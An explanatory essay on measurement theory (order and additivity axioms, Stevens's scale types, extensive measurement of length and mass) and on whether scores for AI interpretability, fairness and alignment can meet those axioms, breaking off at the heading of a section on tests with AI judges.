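# Order and additivity axioms in physical measurement, and whether they can hold for interpretability, fairness and alignment

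## What it means for a number to measure an attribute

Measurement theory is the study of when numbers can represent properties of things, and which conclusions about the things follow from arithmetic on the numbers. Its standard examples come from physics. People can add two lengths or two masses because the sum corresponds to something they can physically do, such as laying two rods end to end or putting two weights in the same pan of a balance. Developers, auditors and regulators now also score artificial intelligence (AI) systems, in some cases for properties like interpretability, fairness and alignment. The conclusions people can draw from such a score depend on how closely the property resembles length in certain respects, most of which they can check.

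Some numbers are only labels. A footballer who wears 20 does not have twice as much of anything as a team-mate who wears 10, and the numbers would still tell them apart if they swapped shirts for good. A thermometer reading carries more information. Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of an object at 60 degrees Celsius, which is not twice as hot as one at 30. The ratio between the two readings depends on where the scale puts its zero. It is about 1.6 in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 140 and 86, and about 1.1 in kelvins, which start from absolute zero. But on all three scales the first object is hotter, and the step from 30 to 60 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 60 to 90. Celsius readings therefore measure temperature, but only some of the arithmetic we can do with them describes it.

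### Order, concatenation and representation

An attribute is the property that someone wants a number to measure, such as length, temperature or fairness. To measure it, people first need a way to compare objects without numbers. They can compare the lengths of two rods, for example, by laying them side by side and seeing whether one extends past the other. These comparisons give an order, the relation "at least as long as". For rods, this order is transitive (if a is at least as long as b, and b is at least as long as c, then a is at least as long as c) and complete (any two rods can be compared this way). Measurement theorists call an order with both properties a weak order.

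Concatenation combines two objects into a third that also has the attribute. For example, two rods laid end to end make a longer rod. Not every attribute has an operation that works like this. Pouring a cup of water at 30 degrees into another cup's worth at 30 degrees gives two cups of water, but the temperature is still 30 degrees, not 60.

A representation is an assignment of numbers to objects that preserves the relations found among them. If φ(a) is the number for rod a, and a∘b is the rod made by joining a and b, a representation of length has to satisfy two conditions:

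- φ(a) ≥ φ(b) exactly when a is at least as long as b
- φ(a∘b) = φ(a) + φ(b)

The representational theory of measurement treats measurement as a mapping from objects and the relations between them to numbers and the relations between those numbers. The philosopher Patrick Suppes laid its foundations in the 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the most influential mathematical theory of measurement to date.

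One of the two central problems in *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) is representation, or whether any assignment of numbers preserves the relations among the objects being measured. None does if the comparisons run in a circle, with a above b, b above c and c above a, because no three numbers can be ordered that way. For length and mass, a set of testable axioms about ordering and combining objects guarantees that a representation exists.

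The other problem is uniqueness, or how many different assignments would do equally well. Suppose people know only the order of three rods by length. The numbers 1, 2, 3 represent them, and so do 1, 50, 51. Suppose they then find that two copies of the shortest rod, end to end, match the middle one, and that the shortest and the middle together match the longest. The numbers 1, 50, 51 no longer work. Only multiples of 1, 2, 3 do, so the only choice left is the unit. It could be inches or centimetres, which *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) calls "equally legitimate". The changes that turn one legitimate assignment into another are the permissible transformations, and they give a test for any statement about measured things. If the statement is true in one legitimate set of numbers and false in another, its truth depends on the choice of numbers and not on the objects alone.

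### Four scale types

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute about addition. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) recounts how a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether anyone can measure human sensation. The committee's test case was a loudness scale by Stevens, a Harvard psychologist, and its 19 members never agreed. One of them held that a law relating sensation to stimulus is meaningless until someone defines the addition of sensations. Stevens answered that there are several kinds of measurement, and that they need not all depend on adding objects together.

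| Scale type | Changes that lose no information | Statements that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | "the same", "different" |
| Ordinal | any increasing function | also "more" |
| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | also "how much more", relative to another difference |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | also "twice as much" |

Stevens counted all four as measurement because in each case someone assigns numerals by a rule. Physicists such as Norman Campbell thought this too broad, and denied that sorting or ranking things justifies using numbers. This part of the disagreement is mostly about the word "measurement". The middle column of the table matters more in practice, and it applies whichever way one uses the word.

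The numbers on football shirts are Stevens's own example of a nominal scale. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI safety benchmark, a standard set of test prompts, from the industry association MLCommons. Numbering its 12 hazard categories, which include privacy, defamation and hate, would also give a nominal scale, because any order would do. An analyst can count the failures in each category and find which category has the most, but an average category number, such as 6.3, would be meaningless.

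The Mohs scale, the standard ordinal scale in physical science, runs from 1 for the softest minerals to 10 for the hardest, but equal gaps on it need not be equal differences in hardness. AILuminate's grades are also ordinal: a chatbot gets one of five, from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. Averaging these grades can mislead, because which chatbot has the higher mean can depend on how the grades are numbered. Suppose the grades are numbered 1 to 5, and hypothetical chatbot A gets 1, 2 and 5 on three hazards while chatbot B gets 3, 3 and 3. B has the higher mean, 3 against about 2.7. But the grades fix only an order, so they could equally be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, which would raise A's mean to about 4.3 and leave B's at 3. Comparing medians avoids this problem, because B's median is higher under any numbering that preserves the order.

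How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Stevens admitted that, strictly, means "ought not" to be used with ordinal scales, but he thought a ban would probably serve no good purpose because psychologists often got fruitful results that way. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that AI leaderboards routinely treat ordinal scores as interval data, that this reverses the direction of some estimated effects, and that collecting more data cannot correct the error. Both positions can be right, because the size of the error depends on how unequal the steps between scores are. A reader given an average of grades can at least assign the grades different numbers in the same order a few times and check whether the conclusion holds.

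Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Their makers used equal expansions of a fluid to mark equal steps of temperature, then chose a convenient zero. Calendar dates are similar. The year 2000 is not double the year 1000 in any meaningful sense, because a calendar with a different starting year would change the ratio. Lengths of time do have meaningful ratios, so one period can be double another.

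For AI, the clearest interval example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number for a model's general capability, published by the research group Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They suppose that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. They then look for the values that best fit some 1,300 published scores. The data leave two things open. Adding the same constant to every capability and every difficulty changes no difference between them, so it changes no predicted score. Dividing all capabilities and difficulties by a positive number k, while multiplying every α_b by k, changes nothing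 either. These are exactly the transformations x → ax + b, and so the researchers have to choose a zero and a unit themselves.

Ho and colleagues placed zero at the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as Celsius sets the freezing point of water at 0 and the boiling point at 100. This changes the ratios between scores. On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 2.65 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97, a ratio of 1.35. On the index the ratio is 1.15. Both ratios depend on where zero is placed, so neither is a fact about the models. Ratios of differences between scores stay the same. Ho and colleagues put o1-mini about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and it remains there whatever zero and unit are chosen.

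Epoch AI intends a gain of 10 points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this equality comes from the S-shaped curve, which Ho and colleagues assumed partly for simplicity. Thermometry once had a similar problem, because different fluids expand at different rates as they warm, so the choice of fluid affected which temperature steps counted as equal.

Chatbot arenas, websites where users vote between two anonymous answers, produce similar ratings. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fit such ratings to about 137,000 votes from a French government arena. They centre the ratings on 1000, which they describe as "only a reference point", and scale them so that a 400-point lead means predicted odds of ten to one of winning a vote. The gap between two ratings therefore has a concrete meaning, but because the choice of 1000 is arbitrary, a rating of 1200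 is not 20 per cent better than a rating of 1000.

A ratio scale needs a zero that isn't set by convention. Length, mass and temperature in kelvins have one, and so does the electricity a company uses to train a model. If one training run took 2 gigawatt-hours and another took 1, the first used twice as much electricity, whatever the unit.

Stevens also suggested that when a scale's type is unclear, one can change the numbers and check whether they still serve every purpose they served before. If adding a constant loses nothing, the scale is not a ratio scale. If squaring or cubing the values also loses nothing, it is not an interval scale either. If any two values can be swapped without loss, the numbers are only labels.

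### A scale of what?

The result of Stevens's procedure depends on the attribute as well as the numbers. Eighty correct answers are exactly twice forty, because a count of answers has a true zero and a natural unit. As measures of knowledge of the subject, the same scores may support only the conclusion that one candidate knows more than the other, because the second forty questions could be much harder than the first and a candidate who scores zero may still know something.

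METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. In January 2026 METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Hours have a true zero, so a model with double the horizon can complete tasks twice as long, but this does not establish that it is twice as capable. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the horizon, so steady growth on the index meant exponential growth in hours. Capability therefore cannot be both proportional to the horizon and linear in the index, and benchmark results alone do not settle which scale measures it better.

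Arena ratings are computed from votes that record what users prefer, so they may not measure capability. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, length and other features of presentation, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten ranks. They found no sign that the adjusted ranking tracked capability better than the raw one. The rating model's arithmetic is equally sound for both rankings, so the doubt is about which attribute they measure.

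### Interpretability, fairness and alignment

Interpretability, fairness and alignment have no settled definitions, so the ones here are working definitions. Interpretability is how readily a person or a procedure can explain a model's outputs, though some researchers use the word for how much of the model's internal computation they have traced. Fairness is how a system's treatment of different people or groups compares. Rival criteria compare different things, such as the share of each group that gets a loan or the share of creditworthy applicants in each group whom the system refuses. Alignment is how far a system's behaviour fits a stated specification or set of values. Some researchers define it instead by how well the behaviour fits the user's intentions, or by the goals that produce the behaviour.

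These differences in definition arise before any question of scale type. Two auditors who start from different definitions can rank the same two systems in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

Perrier (2025) writes in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that physical measurement often relies on well-established axioms, such as the additivity of length. Many attributes of AI, including interpretability, fairness and alignment, are instead "at best, partially overlapping or ill-defined", and the theoretical basis for combining or even ordering them "can be tenuous". "Combining" covers two different operations here. An auditor may merge several criteria into one score for one system, as when a fairness rating blends two error rates. Or an engineer may join two systems into a larger one, which is the counterpart of laying rods end to end. The two should be kept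 separate because an attribute could support one operation and not the other.

Perrier's remedy is to develop a general measurement theory of AI. It would take its axioms from the representational theory and its formal language from measure theory, the mathematics underlying probability. It would also draw on the practical traditions of metrology (the science of units and calibration) and psychometrics (which infers unobserved traits from patterns of responses). He divides AI into five layers, from the physical hardware up to a "contextual/emergent" layer where he places alignment with human values. Engineers can already measure voltage and energy at the bottom layer, but he says formal definitions at the top remain in flux.

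Perrier also makes two more specific proposals. The first would require anyone making a measurement claim to state four things: the objects and the relations among them, the number system, the mapping from one to the other, and the transformations that leave the meaning unchanged. This would answer the representation and uniqueness questions in writing, and a fairness score that came with such a statement would be much easier to judge. The second would define an "AI observable" as a measurable function, in the sense of measure theory, on the possible states of an AI system. Perrier hopes that this would expose ill-defined measurements. It looks like a weak test, since almost any score that a program can compute from a system would pass, whether or not the score preserves an order that anyone cares about.

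The paper is an outline and does not check whether any attribute satisfies the axioms. Perrier's examples of scale types are model architectures for the nominal scale, leaderboard ranks for the ordinal, a "hypothetical" capability score for the interval, and training time, energy use and parameter counts for the ratio. He does not use interpretability, fairness or alignment as an example of any scale.

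### The order of the tests

The axioms for length and mass are the standard of comparison. The first thing to check for a score of interpretability, fairness or alignment is order, which every scale above the nominal requires. People or instruments must be able to compare any two systems on the attribute, and their comparisons must not form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. If the attribute has several criteria, the next check is whether a single score can combine them without the choice of weights deciding the result. The check for additivity is whether, when systems are joined, the score for the whole equals the sum of the scores for the parts. Some scores pass only because their formula forces them to add, which is weaker evidence that the attribute is additive than observing that the scores add.

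When systems cannot be joined in a suitable way, conjoint measurement can still derive interval scales for two factors from the order of their joint effects. Operationalists and realists disagree about whether an attribute without an agreed definition can be measured at all. Operationalists identify an attribute with the procedure for measuring it, while realists hold that the attribute exists whether or not anyone measures it.

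## The axioms that give length and mass their scales

An equal-arm balance lets people compare and combine masses without numbers, much as they do with rods. The heavier object sinks, and two objects in the same pan count as one combined object. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, describe the balance in a vacuum, which removes air's small upward push on bulky objects.

One list of axioms fits both procedures. Here a ≿ b means a is at least as long (or as heavy) as b, a ≻ b means a is longer (or heavier), and a ~ b means the two match. As before, a∘b is the object made by combining a and b, and na is n copies of a combined.

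| Axiom | In symbols | In words, for rods |
|---|---|---|
| Weak order (transitivity) | if a ≿ b and b ≿ c, then a ≿ c | Comparisons never run in a circle |
| Weak order (completeness) | a ≿ b or b ≿ a | Any two rods are comparable |
| Commutativity | a∘b ~ b∘a | Swapping the rods does not change the total |
| Associativity | (a∘b)∘c ~ a∘(b∘c) | It makes no difference which join comes first |
| Monotonicity | a ≿ b exactly when a∘c ≿ b∘c | Adding the same rod to both sides leaves the comparison unchanged |
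| Positivity | a∘b ≻ a and a∘b ≻ b | The joined rod is longer than either part |
| Solvability | if a ≻ b, there is a c with a ≻ b∘c | Some rod fits into the gap between a longer rod and a shorter one, with room to spare |
| Archimedean | for any a and b, there is an n with na ≿ b | Enough copies of a short rod will match or pass a long one |

Most of these axioms seem obvious for rods, but they are less obvious for other attributes, such as usefulness, where combining two things means owning both. A hat is more useful than a left shoe, but if we add a right shoe to each side, the pair of shoes may well be more useful than the hat and one shoe. Monotonicity then fails, and no additive numbers for usefulness can exist, because if the hat's number were higher than the left shoe's, adding the right shoe's number to both would keep the hat's total higher.

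An Olympic medal table that ranks countries by golds, and uses silvers only to break ties, violates the Archimedean axiom. Pooling medals is commutative, associative, monotonic and positive, but no number of silvers outranks one gold. Additive numbers can't represent this ranking either, because if a silver had any positive value, enough silvers would be worth more than a gold.

### Which axioms people can test

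Anyone with a few rods can test commutativity, associativity, monotonicity and positivity. One clear failure is enough to reject an axiom, but no number of successes proves it for every rod. Some tests need copies of an object. Testing monotonicity on a balance, for example, requires two matching weights as c, because one weight cannot sit in both pans.

Transitivity is also testable, but the instrument's sensitivity limits the test. Suppose a balance tips only when the difference is more than a gram, and three weights have masses of 100, 100.6 and 101.2 grams. The first balances the second and the second balances the third, but the third outweighs the first. Taken literally, these observations violate the axiom. Krantz, Luce and colleagues (1971), in the introduction to *Foundations of Measurement*, explain why physicists keep the axiom despite such cases. A more sensitive balance separates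 at least one of the pairs that seemed to match, and the results come closer to a weak order. One can always find other weights that produce the same problem on the better balance, but the results keep improving as the instruments do. That is a good reason to think the violations come from the balance and not from the attribute. There would be much less reason to think so if better instruments did not make an attribute's inconsistencies shrink.

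The Archimedean axiom, by contrast, is "not directly testable", according to Luce and Suppes. People can confirm it for a particular pair of rods by laying copies of the short one end to end until they pass the long one. But they cannot refute it that way, because even if a million copies fall short, a few more might be enough. We know that the medal table violates the axiom only because we know its ranking rule.

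Solvability requires that whenever one rod is longer than another, there is a third rod that can be added to the shorter one with the total still shorter than the longer one. A box that contains only rods of 1, 2 and 3 centimetres fails this requirement, because a rod added to the 2-centimetre rod would have to be shorter than 1 centimetre to keep the total below 3. These rods still have lengths. No real collection of rods satisfies the axiom. Two copies of a rod a are longer than a alone, so there must be a rod c such that a and c together are shorter than the two copies, which makes c shorter than a. There must then be a rod d such that c and d together are shorter than a. Two copies of the shorter of c and d are therefore shorter than a. The same argument can be repeated for that rod without end, so the axiom requires arbitrarily short rods. Falmagne (1975), in *A Set of Independent Axioms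 For Positive Hölder Systems*, calls the assumption of infinitely small objects "neither necessary nor reasonable" and offers a system without it.

Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, call an axiom necessary if it must hold whenever an additive scale exists. Every axiom in the table is necessary except solvability, which they call structural because it only limits which collections of objects the theorem covers. If a necessary axiom really fails, there is no additive scale for that order and that way of combining. If solvability fails, the usual proof doesn't apply, but an additive scale may still exist.

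### Building a ruler

To turn comparisons into numbers, people build a standard sequence, a series of objects that increase in equal steps. For length, they choose a unit rod, e, and make copies of it. One copy is the first member of the sequence, two copies end to end are the second (2e), three are the third (3e), and so on. Krantz and colleagues point out that a metre stick marked in millimetres conveniently provides the first 1,000 members of such a sequence.

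If a rod b is longer than 7e and shorter than 8e, its length is between 7 and 8 units. To narrow this range, we can find a rod t, ten copies of which match e. If b is longer than 73 copies of t and shorter than 74, its length is between 7.3 and 7.4 units. Using copies of a rod a hundredth as long as e might narrow the range to between 7.34 and 7.35, and each finer sequence narrows it further.

The procedure relies on the axioms at almost every step. Associativity lets us write 8e without specifying the order in which we joined the copies. Positivity and transitivity ensure that b falls into only one gap, because if 8e is longer than b, then so are 9e and every later member. The Archimedean axiom guarantees that the counting ends. The procedure also assumes that the copies match, which in practice means checking them with something more sensitive than the comparison we want to make.

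A rod b can be measured to a fraction of a unit without using smaller rods. If ten copies of b, laid end to end, reach past 73 unit rods but not as far as 74, then b is between 7.3 and 7.4 units long. A hundred copies give the next decimal place. *A Set of Independent Axioms for Extensive Quantities* (Suppes, 1951) uses this method to define the scale. It considers every fraction m/n such that n copies of the object are no longer than m copies of the unit, and assigns the object the greatest lower bound of these fractions.

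### Why the numbers add, and why only the unit is free

Suppose that b is between 73 and 74 tenths and another rod, c, is between 41 and 42 tenths. Now join b and c. Replacing b with 73 tenths makes the joined rod shorter, by monotonicity, and so does then replacing c with 41 tenths. So b∘c is longer than 73 + 41 = 114 tenths. By the same reasoning it is shorter than 74 + 42 = 116 tenths. The sum of the two separate lengths is also between 11.4 and 11.6 units, so the length of the joined rod and the sum of the lengths differ by less than 0.2. With hundredths they differ by less than 0.02. As the steps get finer the possible difference shrinks towards zero, which leaves only

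φ(b∘c) = φ(b) + φ(c).

Extensive measurement rests on an order and a joining operation, called concatenation, that satisfy these axioms. The main part of its representation theorem is that, if the axioms hold, we can assign positive numbers to objects in a way that preserves their order and turns joining into addition.

The uniqueness theorem uses the same counting. Suppose ψ is another additive scale for the same rods. Because ψ is additive, its value is 73ψ(t) for 73 copies of t and 10ψ(t) for the unit rod e. Since b is between 73 and 74 copies of t, the ratio ψ(b)/ψ(e) is between 7.3 and 7.4, as it is for φ. Finer steps narrow this interval in the same way for both scales, so the two scales give the same ratios. They can differ only in the number for e, which is the choice of unit.

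Additivity is also why the zero of length isn't arbitrary. If we added 5 to every length, rods of 3 and 4 would become 8 and 9, which sum to 17, but the rod made by joining them would go from 7 to 12. The shifted numbers would still put the rods in the right order, but the length of a joined rod would no longer equal the sum of the lengths of its parts.

The full theorem assumes an endless supply of rods, but simple cases don't need it. Luce and Suppes consider a finite set of weights that all balance one another. They assign each pile the number of weights it contains, and these numbers add when two separate piles go into the same pan. Any other additive scale must assign the same number, k, to each weight, and therefore kn to a pile of n weights. So a box of identical weights is enough for a ratio scale, and people can use it to weigh other things.

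Even without copies, a few comparisons can limit the ratios. Krantz and colleagues give an example with five rods, numbered from shortest to longest. Rods 1 and 2 together are longer than rod 5, and rods 1 and 5 together are longer than rods 3 and 4 together. If additive lengths x₁ to x₅ exist, then

2x₁ + x₂ > x₁ + x₅ > x₃ + x₄ > 2x₂,

so x₁ is more than half of x₂. Nobody has counted a single unit, but "more than half as long" already follows. "Exactly 0.8 times as long" does not, since many sets of numbers fit the same comparisons.

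### How the theory developed

In an 1887 essay, the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz asked what it means to express relations between real objects with numbers and units, and when people may do so. Narens and Luce credit him with recognising that mass and length have the same structure as the positive numbers under addition. He stated physically plausible assumptions about ordering and combining, and showed that an additive scale follows from them.

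The mathematician Otto Hölder published a more rigorous version in 1901, which Michell and Ernst (1996) translated into English in *The Axioms of Quantity and the Theory of Measurement*. Hölder assumed seven axioms, including that magnitudes form a continuum with no gaps, and proved from them that every ratio of two magnitudes corresponds to a positive real number. He also proved the Archimedean property and commutativity, which other versions take as axioms. Most later representation theorems depend on his result.

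In the introduction to the translation, Michell doubts that Hölder meant his "sum" to be something people could observe, like laying rods end to end. Hölder was asking what structure an attribute must have for its ratios to be numbers, and showed little interest in how anyone would find out whether an attribute has that structure. If Michell is right, an attribute could have an additive structure even when people can't join the objects that have the attribute, but they would then need some other kind of evidence for that structure.

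In his 1951 paper, Suppes identified two defects in Hölder's system. Hölder treated equality as identity, although two different rods can have the same length. He also required a magnitude for every positive real number, but the masses in an actual collection could all be whole multiples of one unit. Suppes removed both defects and proved representation and uniqueness theorems for the new system. He admitted that it still unrealistically assumed an infinite set of objects and a perfectly sensitive instrument.

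Accounts differ on how much of the uniqueness result was new. Narens and Luce say that Helmholtz had already shown that two such scales can differ only by a constant factor. Diez (1997), in *A Hundred Years of Numbers*, says that the early axiomatic tradition ignored how different representations were related, and that Suppes first combined the two questions properly.

Krantz and colleagues extended the approach in 1971. They treated axioms as empirical laws stated without numbers, so researchers can decide whether a measurement procedure works for a new attribute by testing whether the laws hold for it. They also showed that people can sometimes use conjoint measurement to build a standard sequence without joining objects.

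### Magnitudes that people measure without adding

Much of physics uses magnitudes that do not add. Norman Campbell dealt with this in 1920 by distinguishing fundamental from derived measurement. Fundamental measurement does not depend on any earlier measurement, and for Campbell it required a way of combining objects that behaves like addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists length, area, volume, duration, weight and electrical resistance among his fundamental magnitudes. Derived measurement depends on earlier measurements of other magnitudes.

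Density is the standard example of a derived magnitude. A block with a mass of 200 grams and a volume of 100 cubic centimetres has a density of 2 grams per cubic centimetre. Two such blocks together have a mass of 400 grams and a volume of 200 cubic centimetres. Their density is still 2 grams per cubic centimetre, because mass and volume both add and their ratio doesn't change.

Krantz and colleagues argue that density is not strictly a ratio scale, because physicists could record the square of mass over volume, or some other power, and rewrite their equations to match. For length, joining rods end to end rules this out, because squared lengths do not add. Density has no such operation to fix the power. "Twice as dense" still has a clear meaning, which comes from mass: a litre of one substance has twice the mass of a litre of the other.

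Campbell classed temperature as derived too, because people measured it through something else, such as the volume of a column of mercury. In 1966 the philosopher Brian Ellis put such measurement in a separate category, associative measurement, which relies on the order of one quantity matching the order of another, as when the mercury stands higher the hotter the object is.

Temperatures can be combined by averaging. Narens and Luce give the example of mixing two gases in fixed proportions. If we always mix equal parts of the same gas, gas at 20 degrees and gas at 40 degrees give a mixture at 30. The mixture is cooler than one of its parts, so positivity fails. Associativity fails as well. Mixing 20 with 40 and then the result with 80 gives 55 degrees, but mixing 40 with 80 first and then the result with 20 gives 40 degrees. Monotonicity still holds, because replacing one of the gases with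 a hotter one always makes the mixture hotter. Under some further conditions, an operation that averages in this way is enough for an interval scale. So even when an attribute doesn't add, people may be able to learn more than its order from how it combines.

Whether a magnitude counts as "derived" depends on what people can currently do with it, so the label may change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a derived magnitude becomes fundamental if someone discovers a suitable operation. Luce and Suppes say that calling density derived does not imply that it cannot be measured fundamentally.

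### How much of additivity is a choice

Whether numbers add depends on how people combine the objects. Two 6-ohm resistors give 12 ohms in series, one after the other. In parallel, side by side, they give 3 ohms, which is less than either. Conductance, the reciprocal of resistance, does add in parallel, since 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3.

Ellis raised a similar possibility for length, in which people combine rods at right angles and take the distance between the free ends as the result. Rods of 3 and 4 then give 5 instead of 7, and the squares of their lengths add (9 + 16 = 25). A third rod goes at right angles to the span of the first two, so a rod of 12 extends the 5 to 13 (25 + 144 = 169). This operation satisfies the axioms just as well as laying rods in a line. It is commutative, associative, monotonic and positive, and enough copies of a short rod will span any distance. But four unit rods joined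 this way span only two ordinary units, so on this scale a two-metre rod is four times as long as a one-metre rod.

Ellis holds that only convenience and simplicity stop us from measuring length by joining rods at right angles. Bozin (1998) reports in *Alternative Combining Operations in Extensive Measurement* that Krantz and colleagues agreed with Ellis that this operation is a genuine alternative for length, but Bozin argues that it is not. According to *Alternative Scales for Extensive Measurement*, Bozin's reason is that only the combining operation can conclusively distinguish one extensive quantity from another. People who joined rods at right angles would then be measuring something else, perhaps the area of a square with the rod as its side.

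This looks to me like a disagreement more about the word "length" than about rods, because both sides accept the same observations about which rods are longer and what happens when someone joins them either way. "Twice as long" is incomplete until people agree which way of joining rods they mean, and for length they settled that by custom long ago.

Even with the rods in a straight line, we don't have to represent joining by addition. We could instead give each rod the number 2 raised to the power of its length. Rods of length 3 and 4 then get the numbers 8 and 16, and the joined rod of length 7 gets 128, which is 8 × 16. These numbers preserve the order of the rods but represent joining by multiplication. A slide rule works on the same principle. The distance from the start of the scale to each mark is proportional to the logarithm of the number printed there, so placing two distances end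 to end multiplies the printed numbers.

Diez says that there is no formal reason to prefer the additive scale to the multiplicative one, and that people choose on grounds like simplicity. On the multiplicative scale, a rod that matches two copies of another gets the square of the other's number instead of double. Both scales express the same physical fact with different arithmetic. Once people have chosen the operation and decided to represent it by addition, only the unit is left to choose. No choice of numbers would help for an attribute like usefulness in the shoe example, since monotonicity has to hold on the multiplicative scale too.

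### Where addition is only approximate

The additivity of mass is an empirical claim, and strictly speaking it is false. A deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, consists of one proton and one neutron. Physicists often state such masses as energies, in millions of electronvolts (MeV). The proton has a mass of about 938.3 MeV and the neutron about 939.6 MeV, for a total of roughly 1,877.8 MeV. The deuteron's mass is about 1,875.6 MeV, which is 2.2 MeV, or about 0.12 per cent, less than that total. The difference, known as the mass defect, corresponds to the energy released when the two particles bind.

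Some failures of addition disappear when the quantity is rescaled. In relativity, speeds in the same direction do not simply add, although they seem to in everyday life. Two speeds of half the speed of light combine to give 0.8 of it. The result depends only on the two speeds, and a rescaled version of speed, called rapidity, adds exactly. Rescaling does not work for mass. A proton and a neutron have a total mass of 1,877.8 MeV when they are far apart, and less when they are bound together. Since the same two masses can lead to different totals, no rescaling of the separate masses could always give the right total without information about how the parts interact.

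The error is far too small to notice for weights in a pan. Even burning hydrogen in oxygen changes the total mass by less than one part in a billion. A shopkeeper can therefore reasonably add masses without a correction, but omitting it in nuclear physics would be a serious mistake.

People discover how the objects compare and what happens to those comparisons when they combine the objects in a particular way. The unit is a convention, as is the use of addition to represent the combining and, if Ellis is right, the choice of operation. Perfect transitivity and an endless supply of rods are idealisations, and the additivity of mass is an approximation whose error physicists can calculate. Anyone who claims that some other attribute adds would need to name the operation, show that the testable necessary axioms hold for it, and estimate roughly how large the errors are.

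## Testing whether AI systems can be put in order

Two rods can be compared for length by laying them side by side. No procedure for comparing the interpretability, fairness or alignment of AI systems is that direct, so a judge usually makes the comparisons. The judge may be a person or, increasingly, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. If the judge ranks system A above B, B above C, and C above A, the judge may have made a mistake, or the attribute may have no single order.

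If an auditor calculates one number per system, such as the difference between two groups' loan approval rates, ranking the systems by that number cannot produce a cycle. It is still an open question whether that order ranks the systems by fairness. A transitivity test is informative only when a judge compares the systems directly, pair by pair.

### Collecting the comparisons

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether 20 chatbots can be ordered by alignment, defined as how closely their replies follow a published specification. The objects are specific versions of the chatbots with specific settings, because an update may change their behaviour. A judge compares them by answering a question, such as which of two replies to the same request departs less from the specification. The conditions are the set of requests, the judge and the wording of the instructions. All of these have to stay the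 same, or an apparent cycle might only mean that the judge answered a different question for each pair.

The judge then compares every pair, which makes 190 pairs for 20 chatbots. No pair can be skipped, because if A beats B and B beats C, only a direct comparison of A with C can reveal a cycle. The judge should also see each pair in both orders, since LLM judges often favour a reply because it comes first, or because it comes second. If the verdict flips when the order changes, the auditor can record a tie.

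A judge who says that two replies cannot be compared has reported a failure of completeness. A tie is not such a failure, because a judge who finds two replies equally close to the specification has still ordered them. A judge may be unable to compare replies when an attribute has several criteria that favor different replies. Many tests hide such cases by forcing the judge to pick one reply.

If there are no ties, the auditor can detect any cycle by checking groups of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. Otherwise A beats C, and A, C and D form a cycle. Any longer cycle can be shortened in the same way until only three systems remain. Twenty chatbots form 1,140 groups of three. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce cycles in about a quarter of these groups, because two of the eight possible results for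 three pairs are cycles.

### Ties that do not carry over

An AI judge may tie chatbot A with B and B with C but not A with C, just as the balance that misses differences of up to a gram does with three weights. In 1956 the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced the semiorder to describe such cases. Each object still has a number, but a ranks above b only when

φ(a) > φ(b) + δ,

where δ is the largest difference that the judge can miss. For this balance, δ is one gram. A tie now means only that two objects differ by no more than δ, so ties need not carry over from one pair to the next. Wins still must. If a exceeds b by more than δ, and b exceeds c by more than δ, then a exceeds c by more than 2δ.

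Comparing three objects in pairs, with wins, losses and ties allowed, has 27 possible results. Thirteen of them fit a weak order. Another six consist of one win and two ties, as with the weights, and a semiorder allows all of these. No numbers with a fixed threshold can produce the remaining eight. Two of those are cycles, and in the other six one object beats a second and the second beats a third, but the first only ties with the third. A test that counts every inconsistent tie as intransitive will therefore overstate how often the objects cannot be ordered.

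### Separating noise from intransitivity

Judges do not always give the same verdict on the same pair, so researchers work with probabilities. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the judge prefers a to b, and suppose that p(a, b) and p(b, c) are both at least one half. There are two common versions of transitivity for such probabilities:

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires p(a, c) ≥ ½.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires p(a, c) to be at least as large as the larger of p(a, b) and p(b, c).

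If A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the weak version requires A to beat C at least 50 per cent of the time, and the strong version at least 70. The weak version is enough to order systems by majority verdict. Under the strong version, if A usually beats B, then A also does at least as well as B against every other system, so ranking systems by their results against one fixed opponent gives the same order whichever opponent is chosen.

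The auditor sees only a sample of verdicts. If A wins 55 of 100 comparisons with B, the two could easily be equal, because chance alone moves such a count by about 5 in either direction. After 1,000 comparisons, a 55 per cent win rate would be hard to explain by chance. But three equal systems will still show an apparent cycle about a quarter of the time, however often the judge compares them, leaving aside exact draws.

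So a raw count of cycles proves little. A better method is to find the transitive set of probabilities that best fits the data, simulate many sets of verdicts from it, and check whether the real verdicts violate transitivity more than almost all of the simulated ones. This accounts for random variation but not for a bias that pushes every repetition the same way, so the judge has to see each pair in both orders.

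### An early test with AI judges

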